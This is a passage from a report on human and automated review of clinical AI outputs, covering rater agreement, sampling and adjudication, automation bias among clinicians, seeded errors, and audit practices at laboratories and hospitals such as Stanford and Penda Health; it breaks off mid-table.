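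These results suggest that a hospital should give reviewers the recording or the patient's record before it spends much time rewording its criteria.

### What a second and third reader add

A second reader can catch errors that the first missed, but the gain depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 outputs, 20 of them unsafe, if every reader has 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity and they make mistakes independently:

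| Rule | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 15 | 49 |
| Two readers, either can flag | 19 | 96 |
| Two readers, both must flag | 11 | 2 |
| Three readers, majority decides | 17 | 7 |

Letting either reader flag an output makes sense before release, when a missed error could reach a patient and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Requiring both to flag it would be a poor safety rule because it catches fewer errors than one reader does.

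For scores on a scale, averaging several readers raises reliability according to a standard formula. If r is the ICC for one reader, the ICC for the average of k readers is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the kidney disease study, the single-rater ICC for accuracy was 0.647. The formula gives 0.79 for two raters, 0.85 for three and 0.90 for five, so adding the second rater helps most. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* reports similar gains, with ICCs of 0.535 to 0.759 for a single rater and 0.775 to 0.904 for the average of three. A high ICC means that another panel of similar raters would give similar scores, but those scores could still be wrong.

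### More readers or more outputs?

A hospital that can pay for 600 readings could have 600 outputs read once or 200 outputs read three times. If n outputs are each read by k different clinicians, the variance of the average score is

(B + W / k) / n

where B is the variance between outputs and W is the variance between readers of the same output. With a fixed number of readings R = n × k, this becomes (k × B + W) / R, which rises with every reader added. So for a precise average, one reader per output is best. At an ICC of 0.647, reading 200 outputs three times gives a standard error about 1.5 times as large as reading 600 outputs once.

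The answer can change if outputs are expensive to prepare, for example because someone must find the recording and remove identifying details. A second reader improves precision for the same money only if preparing an output costs more than 2 × B / W times as much as one reading, or about 3.7 times as much at the same ICC.

Reading more outputs is also better than adding a second reader for finding a rare error. Suppose one output in 1,000 is unsafe and each reader catches half of the unsafe outputs they see. With 3,000 readings, reading 3,000 outputs once gives a 78% chance of finding at least one unsafe output, while reading 1,500 outputs twice gives a 68% chance.

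But reading more outputs can't correct a reader's bias. In the table above, a single reader flags 6.4% of outputs, while a majority of three flags 2.4%, much closer to the true 2%. More readers are also worth paying for when there are no more outputs to read, or when the verdicts will be used as reference labels for testing an AI judge.

A sensible compromise is to have one clinician read most outputs and several clinicians read a random subset. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used a version of this design in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Ten physicians all rated the answers to 200 questions, and two rated each of the other 3,600. On the 200 shared questions, the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612. Overlap also reveals unreliable raters, such as the physician Afrasyab excluded from the July 2026 judge study.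 Dividing the outputs among several clinicians, in random order, keeps one strict reader from determining the overall rate.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication usually means asking a third expert to decide where two readers differ. If the third expert judges independently, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three but takes much less reading. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the third expert would read about 100.

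How the third expert takes part can affect the verdict. Philipp and colleagues had the tenth physician rate the disputed answers without discussion, then counted the votes again. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology*, two doctors instead discussed their differences with a third assessor. Discussion can bring up a fact one reader overlooked, but it also lets a senior or confident colleague sway the others. Teams that use discussion should keep the original ratings, because ratings are no longer independent afterward.

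The result can be biased if the team settles only some of the disagreements. In the first table, the clinicians both flagged 10 outputs and split on 20. Suppose an adjudicator would uphold half of the split flags, and both clinicians were right wherever they agreed. Settling all 20 disagreements adds 10 unsafe outputs to the 10 that both flagged, for a rate of 2.0%. If the team settles only the 10 that the first clinician flagged and counts the other 10 as safe, the rate falls to 1.5%. If it counts the other 10 as unsafe, the rate rises to 2.5%. A team without time to settle every disagreement should settle a random sample and weight the results.

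A similar bias can inflate an AI judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge and a physician agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs, and an expert reviews only the other 100 and sides with the judge on 40. The judge's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. It could not have fallen, because nobody re-checked the 900 agreed outputs, some of which both may have gotten wrong. As with unflagged outputs, the remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed ones.

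QUEST handles disagreement by revising the guidelines, retraining the raters and repeating the evaluation until agreement reaches a target, such as a kappa of 0.7. This target works better for common errors than rare ones. The two clinicians who agreed on 98% of outputs would miss it, and they might most easily reach it by copying each other's rating habits.

### Rubrics and practice rounds

The most striking evidence for using a rubric, a written set of scoring rules, comes from AI graders. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of omissions without a rubric, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.177. A different pair of models reached 0.662 with a rubric. The rubric probably explains much of the difference, but some of it could come from the change of models.

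Fox and colleagues report that a physician graded 20 facts against the same rubric without seeing the models' grades. The physician's grades matched the models' exactly on 14 facts and were never more than one grade away. The physician had written the rubric, so another clinician might match the models less often. A rubric also does not guarantee that physicians will agree. HealthBench's physicians had written criteria to follow and still split on more than a fifth of cases.

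Calibration is a practice round in which raters score the same few outputs and compare their reasons before the main scoring. Yang and colleagues recommend it, and some of the studies they reviewed attributed inconsistent scores to too little training. But calibration does not guarantee agreement. The three experts in *Beyond accuracy* still had poor reliability on safety after calibrating, while the ten German physicians reached their kappa of 0.612 without it. The tasks were too different for this to show that calibration is useless.

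Practice sets for safety review should include known errors and borderline cases, because a small random sample may contain no unsafe outputs. One of QUEST's worked examples uses ten outputs for the first round. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, ten chosen at random have an 82% chance of all being safe.

### Blinding and independence

Blinded raters don't know whether a person or an AI system wrote an output, or which system it was. This keeps their opinion of AI from influencing their scores. Only 41 of the 142 studies in the QUEST review reported blinding their raters, and 80 didn't report whether they had. Tam and colleagues recommend blinding but did not measure how much it changes ratings. A hospital can't blind clinicians in this way when they check drafts of their own notes, but it can still hide an AI judge's verdict or a colleague's rating from them until they have given their own.

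Independence from the developer is a separate safeguard from blinding, because blinded raters may still use criteria that the developer wrote. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. Review on that scale can improve a product, but outsiders can't judge its safety from the number of reviews without knowing how the company chose the responses and how often the physicians disagreed.

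The same concern applies to HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases with criteria developed by physicians. In *MDIA* (2026), TietAI employees report that their own system scored 0.627 on it, ahead of 0.590 for OpenAI's system, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the grading. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, TietAI's system scored 0.659, a change almost as large as the gap between the two products. TietAI could not regrade OpenAI's system because it did not have the individual responses. *MDIA* recommends that companies testing their own products publish those responses and have independent AI judges and clinicians check the grading.

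## Do clinicians catch the errors when they check every output?

Physicians at Davis had to review every AI-drafted note before approving it, and some laws rely on the same safeguard. But reviewing every output fully protects patients only if reviewers recognise every unsafe one. If they recognise a third of the unsafe outputs, as many errors get through as if perfect reviewers had read a random third of all outputs and released the rest unread.

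Physicians caught about a third of the errors in one experiment with AI-drafted patient messages. Part of the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

### What edits to a note can show

Taylor and colleagues asked each of the 31 volunteer physicians at Davis to rate ten drafts on each of two days, but most rated fewer, with a median of 11. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

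Nobody measured how many of these errors reached the signed record. The 5.3% also excludes any errors the physicians missed, because no one else checked.

The vendor supplied separate data on how much physicians had edited 960 of the notes. They changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words.

A physician may have read a note carefully and still left it unedited. The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could reasonably have signed many drafts unchanged. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a draft was unsafe, either. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice, yet they gave all 26 of the drafts they rated a perfect score. These figures come from few notes, and nobody linked the edits to the ratings.

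Many edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians most often changed orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%). Clinicians evidently read many drafts closely enough to correct them.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time. A rise in unedited notes could mean that physicians had become less careful or that the drafts had improved, so someone would have to read a sample of the notes to find out which.

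### Errors planted in patient messages

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

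PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Only five flagged the draft that missed ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted every edited message as properly checked would wrongly include these.

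The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful. They all worked from AI drafts, so the experiment didn't measure how many of the same mistakes they would have made when writing their own replies. Still, if an AI system drafted 10,000 messages and 200 were unsafe, clinicians with a sensitivity of one-third would stop about 67 of the unsafe messages and send the other 133. In an audit, they would need three times as many reviews as perfect reviewers to find a rare error.

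*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the AI-drafted responses. But a low rate of use is weak evidence about the errors in the drafts they do send.

Human review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to notice because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

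### Experiments with wrong advice

Mammography provided an early warning. For Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

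| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may differ in size in practice, because the product was imaginary and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong.

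*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

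The physicians who received only error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received wrong advice in half of their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss on the cases with wrong advice would be about 28 points. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted it.

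The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what participants achieved unaided. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

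### How AI can help on average

These results are compatible with evidence that clinicians often do better with AI than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

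Whether AI raises a clinician's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability q, the clinician's accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the clinician's accuracy when the advice is right and b is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician's accuracy rises to 89.5%. The AI would improve on the clinician's unaided accuracy as long as it was right more than about 73% of the time. But whenever it was wrong, the clinician would be only half as likely to be right as without it.

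In this example, the clinician with AI does slightly worse than the AI alone, which is also common in experiments. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

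Trials of diagnosis also show mixed results. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Access made no statistically significant difference, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

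Automation bias may also be weaker in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison could still have missed a few cases in which a physician adopted a wrong assessment.

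The most important figure for pre-release review is b, the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong. A trial that reports only average accuracy can show that an AI system is useful, but not that clinicians can catch its errors.

### Why errors get past reviewers

Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when errors are rare. A physician who reads 20 drafts each working day, with one in 1,000 unsafe, will see an unsafe one about every ten weeks. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. More than a fifth of those drafts were faulty, so the problem could be worse in a clinic where errors are much rarer.

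Time pressure adds to this. According to *For the record*, clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At 20 notes a day, editing would take an hour and a half.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images. AI improved their estimates overall, but the researchers recorded an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. These cases were not more frequent under the time limit, but the errors were larger.

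The pathologists also showed anchoring, in which a number or suggestion pulls a person's judgment towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a pathologist gives the AI's advice ranges from 0, which means ignoring it, to 1, which means adopting it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 80%, and the pathologist settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, and more experienced pathologists relied on its predictions less.

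A clinician who edits an AI-drafted note usually has not made a separate estimate first. The draft already reflects a choice of which symptoms to mention and how certain to make the diagnosis sound. Fluent writing may make the draft even more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

Reviewers also look less closely where the AI raises no concern. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 cases, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on parts of these images slightly less often and for less time. On healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, however, the readers' specificity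 rose from 21% to 39%.

Omissions are also unmarked. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, but they could compare the draft with the patient's message. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, which would make an omission from a consultation note especially easy to miss.

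### Links, explanations and warnings

Links to sources make checking easier, but people can misread the evidence. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 cases (35%) where they thought at least one did.

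The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer might judge its sources more generously. The sources were also useful overall, as the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. In a clinical note, linking each statement to the recording could expose an invented examination but not a missing fact, which would have no link.

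Explanations have mixed effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. When both the AI's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list 80% of the time and the step-by-step reasoning 30% of the time.

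Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. That comparison used fewer cases, so it could have missed a real effect.

Another possible remedy is to ask clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it doesn't eliminate it. Chanda's physicians all recorded their own answers first, and in the cases where the AI was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. Deciding first could also make good advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped much more when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis.

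With an AI scribe, forming a judgment first could mean writing the whole note, which would defeat the purpose of using one. A clinician could instead jot down the allergies, drug changes and follow-up plan before opening the draft. This would take little time and give them something to compare the draft with.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, provides some direct support for warnings about uncertainty. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

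The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The warnings would be less useful for an error that all three models share, and a green light could then make a clinician less likely to check.

A tool that lists possible omissions gives reviewers specific things to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians each reviewed the tool's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 suggestions meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. The tool found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for an AI judge. Because the clinicians were assessing suggestions, the study doesn't show how many omissions they would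 have found without the tool.

### Seeded errors

A hospital can measure its reviewers' sensitivity during normal work by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among ordinary outputs. Suppose clinicians catch 20 of 30 seeded errors, an estimated sensitivity of 67% (95% confidence interval 49% to 81%). If they correct 40 real errors over the same period, the AI system probably made about 60, and about 20 got through.

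This estimate is reliable only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 127 seeded errors to compare AI with human readers, and warns that such errors can't capture the full variety found in practice. The researchers also found 117 real errors in 800 consecutive reports, most often omissions. A hospital that seeded mainly wrong doses and misspelled names could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors.

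None of these experiments tested whether seeding errors also makes clinicians more careful. Frequent errors alone are probably not enough, given how many the physicians in Biro's study missed. Telling reviewers promptly which errors they missed might help more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so new users could practise on drafts with known errors before they start work. In live work, the software must keep every seeded draft from reaching a patient or the record, even if the clinician approves it.

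## What review rates do medicine and its AI programmes already use?

Medicine checked samples of human work long before it had AI outputs. In US laboratories, cytotechnologists examine cervical smears for abnormal cells that could become cancer. Federal rules (42 CFR 493.1274) require each laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of the cases its staff read as negative. A supervisor or a cytotechnologist with enough experience must do the second reading. Laboratories with only one reader are exempt.

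The laboratory must choose some of the rescreened cases at random from the whole caseload, and others from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It must finish the second reading before it reports the result. The standards of New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), apply the 10% to each cytotechnologist separately. Rescreened slides also count towards the second reader's workload limit, so a laboratory can't add them to a full day's work.

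In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories pushed staff to read smears too fast and missed cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required regulators to limit workloads and set criteria for rescreening. The regulations set the minimum rescreening share at 10% and capped each reader at 100 slides a day.

Critics objected that a 10% sample finds few of the missed cases. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 10,000 smears as negative in a year, and 50 of them contain abnormal cells. A perfect second reader who rescreens a random 1,000 will find about five. The other 45 women will hear that their smears were normal. Taking more of the sample from high-risk patients would help, but rescreening would probably still fail to find most of the missed cases.

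The sample is also a weak test of the cytotechnologist. If a colleague missed twice as many abnormal smears, the laboratory would find an average of ten of those misses a year instead of five, but both numbers vary by chance. If the laboratory investigates anyone with ten or more found in a year, it will wrongly investigate the first cytotechnologist in about 3% of years and catch the colleague in only 54%.

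Laboratories in the UK's screening programme instead gave every negative smear a quick second look. Even if a quick look catches only 30% of the missed abnormalities, it would find 15 of the 50, while a perfect rereading of a random tenth of the smears would find about 5.

The US rules also require a laboratory to re-read any negative smears it still holds from a patient's previous five years when a new smear shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer. This can uncover errors that the 10% sample missed, though by then the disease has had time to develop. A hospital could similarly re-read earlier AI-drafted notes and messages whenever a patient comes to harm.

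### Radiology's move away from scores

In the early 2000s the American College of Radiology launched RADPEER, which built peer review into radiologists' routine work. A radiologist who opens a patient's earlier scan for comparison also scores a colleague's report on it. On the scale used since 2016, 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss, and 3 a miss that the first reader should usually have avoided. The reviewer also records whether the difference was likely to matter clinically. Departments commonly ask for reviews of a few per cent of each radiologist's cases.

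Reviewers have typically recorded serious disagreements in fewer than 1% of cases, so a department can learn little about any one radiologist from the scores. If a radiologist reads 15,000 scans a year, and colleagues review 3% of them and seriously disagree with 0.5% of those, the department will see two or three serious disagreements a year. That is too few to reliably distinguish the radiologist from one who makes twice as many mistakes.

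The low rate may also understate errors. Radiologists may hesitate to give a colleague a bad score, and the method covers only patients who return for another scan, so it relies on a convenience sample rather than a random one.

Many departments have since moved to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive mistakes and good catches from any source and discuss them without scoring the person responsible. The college now accepts such programmes for accreditation. Peer learning probably teaches more per case because the cases are chosen to be instructive, but its cases can't be used to estimate how often errors happen. A hospital that reviewed only its most interesting AI errors would also be unable to estimate its AI's error rate.

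### Stanford's 10% sample

Stanford has published a sampling rate and results for ChatEHR, an AI system in routine use that lets clinicians question a language model about a patient's record (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025. Over the next 12 weeks, users had 16,427 conversations with it, and the team checked a 10% sample for errors.

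The sample contained 719 summaries of patients' records. The team used a method adapted from VeriFact, which breaks a text into single statements and compares each with the record. On average, a summary had 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at least two such errors. In a pilot that July, the averages across 447 summaries were 0.74 and 1.75. A manual review of the pilot's errors found that the model most often confused the order of events, laboratory values or who had done what.

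VeriFact uses a language model to do the comparing, so the 10% is not a human review rate. It also checks only statements that are in the summary, so it would not detect a missing allergy. The error counts don't distinguish a wrong date from a wrong dose.

User feedback was more favourable. Only about 5% of users rated any responses, and 72.6% of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Clinicians may have found a summary useful despite its errors, or may not have noticed them.

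Stanford also runs seven automated tasks, such as looking for patients who may have a surgical infection or qualify for hospice care. For each new task, clinicians label a set of test cases, and the team reruns the test whenever the underlying model changes, because that is when the error rate is most likely to change. The test cases can become outdated as patients and records change, so the team periodically extracts some of the records again and adds clinicians' verdicts from daily use to the test set. The team had no performance figures for some tasks, including one that finds patients to transfer to a less intensive site, because those tasks began before it consistently collected feedback.

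*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care uses for its monitoring plans. Each plan covers whether the system runs properly, remains accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. It must specify what to measure, when to review the results, who is responsible for acting on them and what action to take.

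### Measures chosen by a panel

In *IMPACC Monitoring*, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) describes how it used a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching agreement among experts, to decide what to monitor in its AI scribes. Clinicians, data scientists, researchers and AI officers rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward, and smaller groups then decided what to sample and how to analyse it.

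*Building Trust in AI Scribes* (Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the process produced 14 measure concepts, which cover fairness, robustness, effects on workflow, value and clinicians' experience. UCSF offers the detailed specifications on request, but its monitoring page gives no sample sizes, review rates or intervals.

The feasibility cut-off can exclude important measures. A measure scoring 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility would fail, while one scoring 7 and 5 would pass. Comparing notes with recordings is one of the few ways to find omissions, but it takes so much time that it could easily be excluded in this way.

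Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides from an April 2026 workshop, describes typical monitoring after deployment as dashboards that nobody has the staff to act on. In the same slides, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She and the patient decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." UCSF collects physicians' comments through the scribe's app and is building language models to find those describing critical safety events. It also tracks how much clinicians edit the notes.

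Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also describes relying on users, who rated draft notes out of five stars, joined feedback forums and completed a structured survey on accuracy and thoroughness. These methods are cheap and can reach many clinicians, but they mostly catch errors that clinicians notice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

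### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

British radiologists have detailed instructions for auditing AI, but no required review rate. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which the Royal College of Radiologists published in March, lets each department choose the sample size, audit frequency and thresholds for action, which should reflect clinical risk and workload. The guidance covers imaging products and excludes tools based on large language models, such as AI scribes and tools that draft messages.

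The college asks departments to compare AI results with a reference standard, ideally pathology results or what eventually happened to the patient. It also asks them to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI, and to discuss the AI's errors at the meetings they already hold to learn from human errors.

An example protocol for collapsed lungs starts in shadow mode, in which the AI reads scans but clinicians can't see its results. In the simpler version, staff review every scan the AI flagged, which gives its positive predictive value. The fuller version uses software to search all the reports for collapsed lungs, and an expert settles any differences between the report and the AI. The department can then calculate how much the AI would have added:

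enhanced detection rate = extra cases the AI found / all confirmed cases

If radiologists reported 45 collapsed lungs and the AI correctly found five more, the rate would be 5 out of 50, or 10%. But the protocol counts a scan as a true negative whenever the AI and the report agree that the lung is normal. A collapsed lung that both missed would therefore count as a true negative, making the AI's sensitivity look too high.

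In the college's one example of a threshold, a department could review the affected cases and monitor more closely if disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The example gives no sample size, which is needed to judge whether such a rise is meaningful. With 100 scans in each audit, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily happen by chance. Each audit would need about 325 scans to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a real rise of this size from chance.

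Departments should also be especially vigilant after a change to the AI or the scanner. In one case the college describes, a routine upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of scans that an AI product flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. Staff could see from that share alone that something was wrong, without a reference label for any scan. It would be less useful for detecting a fault that made the AI miss a few more cancers.

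Reviewing every output by hand can be too much work. Balci's *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a post from a company that sells monitoring software, reports that the diagnostics company Unilabs monitored a neurological AI product over 100,000 cases. The product gave more than 100 findings per case. Extracting the results with a language model's help took three days, while the human review was still unfinished after 64 days. Unilabs also studied a button that radiologists used to record whether they agreed with the AI. The button recorded only 70% agreement in a set of cases where they had agreed every time, so a department that used it to track disagreement would have overestimated how often radiologists disagreed.

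### The audit in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had physicians rate a much larger sample than Stanford's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Penda's AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o. The tool checks the record as a clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing but makes the final decision.

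Penda had first audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the AI tool. Its quality team rated 85 of the AI's responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, and could not assess one. It found no harmful responses, which helped persuade Penda's leaders to test the tool more widely. By the rule of three, up to 3% of responses could still have been harmful.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the new version. The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits, or 14%, from about 39,600 eligible visits over 11 weeks. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records without knowing about the AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and one physician rated each of the others.

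The main comparison covered the last seven weeks, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below follow from the published reductions:

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
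| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. Since they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups look smaller. The error rates are less certain, because a stricter or more lenient panel could have produced very different ones.

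A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill in missing information, so some visits may have looked better only because the notes were more complete. That could explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

The audit measured the quality of the whole visit and did not ask physicians to rate the AI's advice. Penda looked for harm from the advice by reviewing the safety reports its staff filed, and found no case in which the advice had directly caused harm. That review could only cover problems that someone had noticed and reported.

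The colour signals could help reviewers choose which visits to read, but a green signal isn't enough reason to skip one. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last treatment signal was red, and in 34% of those where it was green.

### Where the rates come from

None of these rates appears to come from a target error rate. A fixed share, such as the 10% for cervical smears, can't correspond to a single target, because the errors it can detect depend on the size of the laboratory.

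The same is true of AI audits. The table applies the rule of three to three published samples, to show how common an error could be without appearing in them even once:

| Sample | Number checked | Share of the total | Possible rate of an error that never appeared |
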